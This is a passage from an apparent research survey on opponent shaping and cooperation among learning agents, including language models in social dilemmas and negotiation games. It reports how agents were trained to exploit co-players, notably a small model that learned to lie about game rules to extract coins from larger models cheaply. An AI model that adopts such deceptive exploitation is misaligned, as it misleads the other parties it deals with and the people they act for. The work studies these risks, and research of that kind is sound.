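A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

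where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the shaping and A₂(t) is the co-player's current advantage. Agent 1's past matters because its present action affects how well the co-player's earlier actions turn out to have paid. If those actions were good for agent 1, rewarding the co-player now makes it more likely to repeat them.

Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1, agent 1's current advantage is 1, and the co-player's is 3. If agent 1's only past advantage was −2, one step earlier, the sum is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 and the added term is 0.9 × (−1.8) × 3 = −4.86, so the total is 1 − 4.86 = −3.86. If the past advantage was +2 instead, the total is 5.86. The table also shows what happens when the action hurts the co-player.

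| Agent 1's past advantage | Co-player's current advantage | Agent 1's adjusted advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | 5.86 | Agent 1 helps the co-player more often |
| +2 | −3 | −3.86 | Agent 1 avoids hurting the co-player |
| −2 | +3 | −3.86 | Agent 1 withholds help |
| −2 | −3 | 5.86 | Agent 1 hurts the co-player more often |

Agent 1 would gain the same amount from its action in all four cases, so only the added term differs between them. Agent 1 learns to help the co-player after things have gone well for agent 1, and to withhold that help after they have gone badly. The rule resembles the reward threshold of Peysakhovich and Lerer, because agent 1 judges the co-player by how well agent 1 itself has done. Agent 1's results also depend on luck and its own mistakes, so training has to average over many games. In their code, Duque and colleagues weight all past advantages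 equally and divide the added term by 1 + t, which they found worked better. These changes don't affect the signs in the table.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update has a similar form, under a restrictive assumption about how the co-player's policy is parameterized. They also proved that their rule leaves Nash equilibria unchanged. This keeps a pair that has learned to reciprocate stable, but it also means the added term can't move two players out of permanent mutual defection, which is an equilibrium too.

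In a Prisoner's Dilemma of 16 rounds, the trained agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. In a negotiation game, two agents bid for items that each values differently, and both do best when each bids high only for the items it values more. Agents trained on collective return, the sum of rewards, did well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them and they never learned to retaliate. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and withstood a player that always bid high. This was a mild test, because even an unconditional cooperator averaged 0.25 against that player's 0.30.

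They also entered five copies of their agent in Melting Pot's version of Harvest alongside two exploiters. The copies averaged 1.63, on a scale where random play scores 0, and no other method averaged more than 0.94. That figure comes from the best of ten training runs. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) later adopted Advantage Alignment for language models.

For games with more than two players, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies agent 1's past advantages by each co-player's current advantage and sums the products. Since the past advantages are the same for every co-player, an agent harmed by one player learns to withhold help from all its co-players. The formula therefore doesn't solve the free-rider problem seen in Cleanup.

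### Shaping a co-player in order to exploit it

An agent that can influence what others learn can teach them mutual cooperation, but it can also exploit them. The agent described earlier cooperates with probability p after its co-player cooperates and q after it defects. Under tit-for-tat, p is 1 and q is 0, and both players get −1 a round once the co-player learns to cooperate. But when q is 0, any p above one half makes always cooperating better for the co-player than always defecting. At p = 0.6, a co-player that always cooperates gets −1.8 a round, compared with −2 if it always defects, while the agent gets −0.6. The agent is then an extortioner like those of Press and Dyson, and a naive learner will gradually come to cooperate with it.

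LOLA goes a little way in this direction. Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, who averaged −1.99 in that experiment, but the LOLA agent gained more. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that anticipates the update of a LOLA co-player. It scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 a second LOLA agent got, so they found no gain from further levels of anticipation. They left open whether an adversary using other search methods could do better.

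Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built such an adversary in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, whereas their method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a game in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode. After each episode, the co-player updates its policy and M-FOS then picks another. M-FOS learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over 100 episodes, without any formula for how the co-player learns.

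Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. This is below the learner's security value, the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. No fixed policy could have held the learner below that value, but M-FOS exploited the learner's gradual policy updates. It played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then alternated between extortion and outright defection faster than the learner could adapt. Against a co-player that computed an almost exact best response to each new policy, M-FOS used a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

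M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but this result depended on the search method. Lu and colleagues ran M-FOS with both a genetic algorithm and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and reported the better result. With PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is mutual cooperation.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea on language models. They trained two copies of a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play games by answering with a single token. One copy, the naive learner, saw the latest moves and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, trained with a method called ShapeLLM, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training reflected how the learner had changed over those episodes. In a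 Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the ShapeLLM copy averaged 3.96 a round and the naive learner 0.10, whereas two naive learners playing each other got 1 each.

The table compares these experiments. All rewards are averages per round, and the payoffs in the last row differ from those in the first two.

| Shaper | Shaper's reward | Naive learner's reward | Total for the pair | Total for two naive learners |
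|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2.82 | −3.98 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 | −3.96 |
| ShapeLLM | 3.96 | 0.10 | 4.06 | 2.00 |

Collective return rose in every case. In the last case it doubled, even though the learner earned nine tenths less than it would have with another naive learner. As with LIO in Cleanup, the exploitation isn't visible in the collective return.

The same technique can help both sides. In a Stag Hunt, two naive learners usually hunted hare and averaged 1.30, while pairs with a shaper learned to hunt stag and got 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that it got 6 for mutual cooperation. The learner then cooperated and got 2.86, close to the 3 points for mutual cooperation. They also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one in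 which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. Training ordinary agents on collective return produces the same failure.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two actions and no conversation. The shaper also needs a co-player that keeps learning from their games, so a developer can prevent this kind of shaping by not updating a model's weights on its interactions with outsiders.

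### When shapers meet each other

M-FOS can also cooperate. Lu and colleagues first paired it with naive learners and then gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS. The copies ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01 each. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also reports that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners when trained against them, but learns to reciprocate when trained against itself. Its reward is selfish in both cases, so the difference comes from its training partners.

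Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, offer an explanation. A shaper that plays against naive learners learns to extort them, because they give in. When two extortioners play each other and keep learning, each does best by cooperating more, so they come to cooperate. Shapers need both kinds of partner to reach this outcome. In a mixed group of naive learners and shapers, even agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate. In a group of only shapers, all the agents kept defecting, because none could observe a co-player learning and so discover that reciprocity changes the co-player's behavior.

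This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the co-player's actual policy. After one or two simulated steps, that learner still resembles the real co-player, which is itself a shaper, so the agent gets some experience with both naive learners and shapers. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA simulate 20 steps, the simulated learner became too different from the real co-player. Both agents learned to extort, and they earned little from each other.

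COALA-PG trains a single network whose memory spans many episodes, so it can detect changes in its co-player. The main difficulty is assigning credit to actions. A naive learner typically updates on a batch of B games, so the effect of an action in one game on the update is divided by about B, but the changed policy then plays in all B games. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with later rewards from the whole batch and scales down the reward from the current episode to match. The same network fell into mutual defection when trained with the M-FOS rule, which puts too much weight on the current episode.

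COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of co-player they faced. In a two-player version of Cleanup, they got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and to fire their beams less. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by rival methods. When two COALA-PG agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more fairly and fired even less.

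This result is mixed under the second objective. The agents cooperate with equals and protect themselves, but they exploit weaker partners, even those willing to cooperate. Adding naive learners to the training group made the shapers cooperate with each other but did not benefit the naive learners.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) drop the division between naive learners and shapers. They train sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a diverse set of co-players. The models learn to identify their co-players during an episode and play a best response, without any change to their weights. Because this adaptation acts as a fast learning algorithm, the designer doesn't have to specify how co-players learn or make some agents learn more slowly than others. Weis and colleagues report that ordinary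 reinforcement learning on each agent's own reward then leads to cooperation, and they consider the approach scalable.

Adaptation of this kind also weakens the protection that fixed weights offer against shaping. If a model adjusts to its co-player within an episode, the co-player can shape the model's behavior during that episode, even if the developer never retrains it.

### What each method needs to know

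| Method | What training requires |
|---|---|
| LOLA | The co-player's policy parameters, rewards and learning rule; a weaker version estimates the policy from behavior |
| Advantage Alignment | The co-player's actions and rewards |
| M-FOS | A co-player that can restart its learning many times; its policy in matrix games, only its behavior in Coin Game |
| ShapeLLM | The co-player's moves over a long period in which it keeps learning |
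| COALA-PG | A group that includes naive learners and other shapers, whose moves the agent can observe |
| In-context inference | A diverse set of co-players |

Of these methods, LOLA is the least realistic for use between rival developers, since neither is likely to share its model's parameters or commit to a particular learning rule. LOLA agents can instead estimate the other agent's policy from its behavior, which removes the need for shared parameters, but they then cooperate less. In Coin Game, the share of coins they took in their own color fell from about 80% to about 60%.

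This version of LOLA still needs the co-player's rewards, as does Advantage Alignment. Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public in their negotiation game because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair edge over selfish agents. Clifton and Riché warned that rival developers might misstate their valuations.

M-FOS doesn't need the co-player's rewards, and in Coin Game it didn't see the co-player's policy either, yet it averaged 44 points against −25 for a PPO learner. But its training repeatedly restarts the co-player's learning from scratch, which no rival would agree to. A developer would have to train against substitutes, and the results would carry over only as far as the rival's agent learned in a similar way. Training is easier if the rival's model is openly available, as Gemma is, because anyone can train against a private copy. That favors a developer who wants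 to exploit a rival over two developers who keep their models closed and hope to cooperate.

A developer can use COALA-PG or in-context inference without any input from its rival, because it can assemble its own training group. This makes them the most practical methods for developers who don't trust each other, but it also means neither can check how the other trained its agent. An agent trained only against naive learners will try to extort others, while one trained in a mixed group will cooperate with its equals. A developer may not find out which kind it faces until the agents meet.

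## The two objectives compared in language models

Most of the agents described so far were small networks trained from scratch. Language models start with habits learned from human text, which might lead them to cooperate without any special method. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, which first appeared in November 2025, tests this by training one model under both objectives.

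The researchers trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, using three methods. Some copies were trained on their own reward, some on the sum of both players' rewards, and some with Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping rule that encourages reciprocity. The researchers ran each method with eight random seeds and averaged each result over 256 games per seed.

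### Three games

The first game is the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers called the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the model couldn't rely on text about the game in its training data.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents see all the values. Each agent asks for some number of hats, books and balls. If they ask for more of an item than there is, they share the supply in proportion to their requests.

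Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. In each round, each agent receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agents split ten coins, each worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message and then asks for a number of coins, and the same sharing rule applies. Both hands and both requests are revealed before the next round, so an agent can catch a lie and respond to it.

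The agents earn the most together when they report their hands honestly and give all ten coins to the agent that values them more. That agent gets 100 and the other gets 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 in some rounds and 5 in others, for an average of 27.5. An agent that always asks for all ten gets at least five whatever its co-player does, so 27.5 is also the security value.

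Training agents on their own reward made them greedy in all three games, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Trust-and-Split, these agents told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

### Collective return favors the exploited agent

The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split. The totals are sums of the two players' averages.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
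|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Advantage Alignment with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Own reward with own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Summed reward with own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of both rewards do almost perfectly with each other. Against a defector trained on its own reward, they earn 17.5, which is 10.0 less than they could have guaranteed themselves. Advantage Alignment agents earn only 1.3 less than that amount. The sum-trained agents still score higher on collective return, because their total with the defector is 68.1, compared with 56.2 for Advantage Alignment agents. This result meets the condition derived earlier for such a reversal, since the defector gains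 23.1 over mutual defection by exploiting a sum-trained agent, more than twice what that agent loses.

Split No-Comm shows the same reversal, although its cooperators and defectors follow fixed scripts. Two defectors earn 82.5 each. When an unconditional cooperator plays a defector, the cooperator earns 68.3 and the defector 141.7, for a total of 210.0. When an Advantage Alignment agent plays a defector, the agent earns 82.0 and the defector 86.5, for a total of 168.5.

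The summed-reward agents did worse in Trust-and-Split than their objective alone would explain. Against a defector who always asks for everything, an agent that followed the best joint plan would get 50 with the winning hand and nothing otherwise, an average of 25. The trained agents got 17.5, so they must have given up coins in some rounds even when they held the winning hand. They may have deferred to what the defector told them.

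The choice of score matters for a whole population as well. Suppose an agent is equally likely to meet each of the three types.

| Agent trained on | Average own return | Average total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 34.8 | 83.3 |
| Advantage Alignment | 37.6 | 73.8 |
| Own reward | 36.0 | 59.8 |

The summed-reward agent ranks first on collective return and last on own return. The Advantage Alignment agent ranks first on own return, but its lead is small and depends on some co-players also reciprocating. If the population contained no Advantage Alignment agents, the defector would do best, because it earns slightly more than either of the other two agents against cooperators and against other defectors.

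### The costs of Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment agents earn 8.3 less with each other than summed-reward agents do, and much of this gap is due to unreliable training. In each negotiation game, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. If the two greedy runs in Trust-and-Split earned 27.5 with their own copies, the other six must have averaged about 46.3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one run was unstable and did not follow the same pattern as the others.

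The agents also take more than unconditional cooperators when the two meet, by 44.9 to 37.1 in Trust-and-Split and by 134.0 to 102.7 in Split No-Comm. The greedy runs again account for part of the gap. If those runs behaved just like the defectors, the other six would average about 43 in Trust-and-Split, roughly the same as the cooperators they played, but they would still be ahead in Split No-Comm, by about 131 to 114. These rough estimates suggest that even successful training can produce an agent that takes advantage of a partner who never retaliates.

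The method has so far worked only with Qwen-2.5 models. The researchers tried Olmo 3 7B, another open model, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, and in all three runs its output degenerated into malformed text after about 400 training steps. They did not tune the settings for Olmo, so the failure may have been caused by the settings rather than the method.

Simpler remedies didn't work as well. Prompting the untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliable cooperation in the other two games. Varying the training partners wasn't enough either. Unlike the other agents, the Advantage Alignment agents played about half their training games against older versions of themselves. When the researchers kept these older partners but removed the shaping term, the agents became greedy in every game in all three test runs.

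### Training a model to exploit another

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* also reports tests with trained exploiters. In the first test, a Qwen model learned to play against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 17 times as many parameters. GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort.

The Qwen learner did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, for instance, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In a published example, it reasoned about the arithmetic without considering that its co-player might be lying.

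A learner trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, also succeeded, after about 150 steps, though the researchers ran this test only once. The run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in fees, so an attack of this kind doesn't require a large laboratory.

When the researchers trained new learners against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the learners learned to cooperate. This result, averaged over eight runs, fits the earlier table, in which a defector gets 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent and another Advantage Alignment agent gets 41.6.

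The comparison gives Advantage Alignment an edge, though, because its agents had trained extensively on Trust-and-Split, while GPT-OSS-120B played it without such training and with limited reasoning. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B might have rejected a false claim about rock, paper, scissors. The researchers also acknowledge having no worst-case guarantee.

### What other tests reward

Other recent tests of language models measure different parts of the two objectives. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference in which teams built agents to cooperate with strangers in conversational games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile for selfish models. Two studies put models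 from different developers in the same group. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models could announce their moves in advance, and in *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), they played versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules.

| Test | Group welfare | Own return | Resistance to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Main score, based on mutual gains | Not the main score | Some scenarios with uncooperative co-players |
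| Tewolde and colleagues | Average over all models | Main score for each model | Only indirectly, through low own return |
| Shi and colleagues | Average payoffs in each group | Reported for each model | Gap between one model's payoff and the others' |
| Guo and colleagues | Average return, equality and upkeep of the resource | Reported for mixed groups | Fall in a model's return when its co-players change |

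None of these four tests trains an exploiter against the models it evaluates.

The Concordia contest comes closest to testing whether agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Its 25 teams each wrote code around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams couldn't win by buying a better model. The agents haggled over fruit, organized a strike, agreed on a pub, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played social dilemmas on a reality show. Copies of the tested agent were the majority in some scenarios, while in others it was a newcomer among other agents.

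The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible score in each scenario. Agents did worse when a scenario required persuasion or discouraging antisocial behavior. Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational agent" baseline. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests overfitting.

Smith and colleagues included some uncooperative co-players in the held-out scenarios to see whether agents could adapt. But most scenarios rewarded finding mutual gains, so a high ranking is stronger evidence that an agent can cooperate with willing partners than that it can resist exploitation.

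### Selecting models by their own return

Tewolde and colleagues told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. They rescaled the payoffs so that a player gets 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. In a single round with no special arrangements, the models averaged 0.07.

Four kinds of arrangement raised this average. Repeating the game with the same partner raised it to 0.59. Changing partners each round but showing each player's record gave 0.32, or 0.23 if the record also covered the partners' earlier partners. Letting players hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they knew in advance gave 0.70. Binding contracts, under which players paid one another depending on what they did, gave 0.80.

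The scores for individual models show which ones lost out. Without any arrangement, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games and scored −0.13, less than it would have earned if all players had defected. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues call sometimes "overly nice", scored 0.56. Full cooperation gives the players the highest possible total in these games, so a model can score above 1 only if others get less than they would under full cooperation. Ranking models by their own return therefore credits gains made this way as much as gains from skill at cooperating.

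They also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Without any arrangement, this selection drove out the more cooperative models and lowered everyone's payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection for own return increased cooperation and raised the average payoff to between 0.99 and 1.00.

This seems to contradict the finding that training language models to maximize their own reward makes them greedy even in a repeated game. The results probably differ because the simulation changed only how common each model was, and some models already reciprocated, whereas training changes the model itself. A model trained against its own copy can lose its willingness to reciprocate before it learns that reciprocating increases its reward. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about what happens when developers keep training their models against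 one another. It also doesn't include a model trained to exploit the others, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work.

### Models from different developers in one group

In the Diner's Dilemma, one model does well with its own copies and badly with others. Five diners split a bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. Each gets 3 points if all choose cheap and 2 if all choose expensive. A diner always does better by choosing expensive, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

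Shi and colleagues had groups of models play this game for ten rounds. In each round, the models planned privately, announced a choice publicly and then ordered. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, almost always ordered the cheap option and averaged 2.99 each. Five copies of GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive option and got 2.00 each. Any score based on self-play would rank Llama higher.

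When a single Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. With four copies of Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. The groups' totals were 10.30 and 10.50, and would have been 10.00 if all five agents had ordered expensive. As in Trust-and-Split, the exploited agent raised the total but earned much less than it would have by defecting.

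Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as promises, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. Llama's losses were worse when it announced last, after hearing from everyone else, which supports this explanation. But in groups of only Llama agents, they usually announced that they would order expensive and then ordered cheap. Llama therefore also cooperated when its co-players had announced that they wouldn't, so part of the problem may be that it cooperates too readily in this game. The gaps were much smaller in the other five games.

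The payoff gap is a useful warning sign, but it can miss failures to cooperate. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, the gap was zero because every agent ordered the expensive meal and got 2.00. The gap would also be zero between two groups of perfect cooperators. Readers therefore need to consider the level of payoffs as well as the gap, and how a high total is divided.

Guo and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. In their version of Cleanup, agents first had to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Each group played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and kept notes between trials. In teams of identical models, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents as the trials went on. Some agents wrote in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

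The researchers then put five different models in one group. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The group collected more apples than any team of identical models except the all-Claude team. Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. A ranking of teams by collective return would put this group second but would not show which models gave up return for the group's success.

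It is harder to say whether Claude should have stopped cleaning. It earned less than it did in a team of five Claudes, but it couldn't choose its co-players in the mixed group. Claude might have earned even less by refusing to clean if the river had then become too dirty for apples to grow. To find out, the researchers would have to replace Claude with an agent that didn't clean and measure what that agent earned with the same co-players.

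In the Harvest version, Claude did withdraw its cooperation. Among its own copies, it waited for apples to regrow and kept the orchard productive for much longer than the other models did. In the mixed group, it noticed that others took the apples it left, and it began to pick them quickly too. Its return fell to the other models' level, and the orchard ran out as fast as it did in their teams. But no one in the group could punish overharvesters without also giving up apples, and by joining them Claude protected its share of an orchard that was already disappearing. These results come from only three randomly generated settings for each game, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

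## Why resisting exploitation can make conflict more likely

An agent resists exploitation by withdrawing cooperation or refusing demands, which usually harms the agent as well as its co-player. That harm may be worth accepting if the co-player is cheating. But the same responses can cause a conflict that neither side wants if the co-player has made a mistake, has a different idea of what is fair, or can't take back a threat.

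### Mistakes between tit-for-tat players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a single accidental defection makes two cooperating tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other. Suppose each player makes the wrong move with a small probability e each round. The pair is then in one of three patterns: mutual cooperation (3 points each), alternation (2.5 each on average) or mutual defection (1 each). Only an error moves the pair from one pattern to another.

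An error by either player turns mutual cooperation into alternation, so the pair leaves cooperation with a probability of about 2e per round. It leaves mutual defection at the same rate, because a player who cooperates by mistake also starts alternation. During alternation, an error by the player who was about to defect restores cooperation, and an error by the other player leads to mutual defection. Each has probability e. In the long run the pair must enter each pattern as often as it leaves it, which gives

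2e × (share of cooperation) = e × (share of alternation) = 2e × (share of defection)

The shares are therefore 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and each player averages 3/4 + 2.5/2 + 1/4 = 2.25 points a round. The error rate cancels out, so players who make an error once in a thousand rounds also end up at 2.25, though they take longer to get there.

The damage depends on how bad mutual defection is. If mutual defection gave each player −50 instead of 1, the game would be a form of Chicken, and the same shares of the four outcomes would give each player an average of −10.5 a round. A player who always cooperated could never get less than 0, unless it defected by mistake.

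Players can reduce these losses by forgiving some defections. Generous tit-for-tat can overlook each defection with probability up to 1/3 without making defection profitable. At that rate, two generous players take three rounds on average to recover from an error, and together they lose 1 point in each round. With an error rate of 1%, each player averages about 2.97 points per round.

But a constant defector benefits from this forgiveness too. It averages 2.33, which is less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. The forgiving agent averages 0.67, which is below its security value of 1. Murase and Baek's friendly rival avoids this weakness and still recovers from mistakes when it plays a copy of itself, but an agent from another developer may not respond to its mistakes in the same way.

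Agents can also mistake an innocent action for a defection. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem with amTFT, which punishes a co-player when it estimates that the co-player has gained by deviating. Long simulations made the estimates so variable that agents detected defections that hadn't happened, so the researchers compared immediate rewards instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent extreme suffering from advanced AI, lists such false detections as a possible cause of catastrophic conflict. Its example is the false nuclear alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.

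### Bargaining without defection

Conflict can also arise when nobody makes a mistake or tries to cheat. Stastny and colleagues study bargaining problems, which are games with several efficient outcomes where the players disagree about which is best. In their simplest example, two players each choose B or S and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1, and if both choose S, each gets 2.

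The best outcome depends on the welfare function, the rule that ranks outcomes for the group. The table compares three such rules.

| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Reward of the worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both play S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides between B and S | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Their choices differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

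B gives the highest sum of rewards, S gives the worse-off player the highest reward, and the coin toss gives the highest product of rewards. If one developer trains its agent to maximize the sum and another trains its agent to protect the worse-off player, both agents can earn nothing even though each follows a reasonable principle.

Some bargaining problems are easier. If the two good outcomes had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would give each player 2.5 on average, which would be acceptable under every welfare function that treats the players alike. These functions also rule out some unreasonable demands. For example, they all rank (15, 10) above (1, 11). Bargaining is harder when they favor different outcomes.

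Stastny and colleagues tested LOLA and amTFT in self-play and in cross-play, which pairs agents from independent training runs. They used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a repeated version of the game above, Coin Game, and a bargaining version of Coin Game. In the bargaining version, the players can collect one kind of coin only by reaching it together, and it benefits one player more. Each player can also collect coins of its own color alone. Taking only the joint coins maximizes the players' total reward, but a rule that values equality lets the less favored player also take some coins of its own color.

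In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents trained independently usually still cooperated when paired with each other. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the paired agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but its separate training runs settled on different efficient outcomes in the repeated B-or-S game, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

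The researchers scored pairs of amTFT agents in the bargaining Coin Game from 0, when cooperation fails, to 1, when a pair does as well as possible by at least one of the welfare functions. Independently trained agents that maximized the sum of payoffs scored 0.82 with each other but only 0.12 with agents whose welfare function penalized inequality.

The LOLA results in the bargaining Coin Game are less informative. Almost all the runs ended near the equal outcome, so agents that the researchers classed as having different norms barely differed. In the B-or-S game, the researchers also discarded amTFT runs in which agents trained on the sum learned the equal outcome instead. The experiments therefore show what can happen when agents hold different norms, but not how often independent training would lead to different norms.

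The amTFT agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining games. In the B-or-S game, nobody gains from a mismatch, so the agents didn't treat it as defection and had no way to respond. In the bargaining Coin Game, they treated some of a co-player's attempts to follow another fair norm as defection and punished them. Stastny and colleagues had also made the punishment harsher than in the original method by training the punishing policy to minimize the co-player's reward. As a result, a mechanism that protects against exploiters reduced the rewards of two agents that were both trying to be fair.

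### The cost of flexibility

Stastny and colleagues addressed this by letting amTFT follow more than one welfare function. The agent starts with one from a set and draws again if its co-player seems to be following a different one. It punishes only when no such disagreement explains the co-player's behavior. In the B-or-S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the agent that maximized only the sum scored 0.69 with a flexible partner and 0.12 with the agent that followed only the other welfare function.

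But a rigid co-player can take advantage of a flexible agent. If one agent accepts either norm and the other accepts only one, they end up with the rigid agent's norm. In the B-or-S game, the first player's owner would get 2 instead of 4. The table shows what the two owners earn if they decide in advance how flexible to make their agents. It assumes that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either outcome, and it ignores the rounds they lose while searching.

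| | Second agent accepts either outcome | Second agent insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent accepts either outcome** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First agent insists on B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each owner does better by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists. This makes the choice of norms a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both owners randomize, each insists with probability 1/3, so both insist and the agents get nothing in one case out of nine.

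Better training can't completely remove this tradeoff. If both playing S is an equilibrium, the first player can't earn more than 2 against a co-player that sticks to its part of that equilibrium, because otherwise the first player would have a reason to deviate. By the same argument, the second player can't earn more than 1 against a co-player that sticks to B. Stastny and colleagues conclude that a policy that exceeds such limits against agents with other norms can't itself be in equilibrium, and is exploitable in that sense. Agents can also earn much less than these limits. If each responds to the first unexpected move by punishing the other forever, neither ends up with more than the other's harshest punishment allows.

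### Threats and incompatible commitments

Threats increase the harm that conflict can cause, because the threatener promises a harm it would otherwise have no reason to cause. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, she has exploited it. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

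An agent with a reputation for refusing gives rivals little reason to threaten it. Suppose an agent loses 2 points when it gives in to a threat and 50 when a threat is carried out. If it always gives in, every rival threatens it, and it loses 200 points over 100 encounters. If it always refuses, it might deter 99 of those rivals, but the hundredth has already committed to its threat and carries it out. The agent then loses only 50 points in total, but it suffers the worst outcome, a carried-out threat, which it would have avoided by always giving in.

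The LAFF algorithm takes a similar risk in Chicken when it dares in half the rounds against a bully. If a collision had given each player −50 points instead of 0, LAFF would have averaged −24.5 against the bully.

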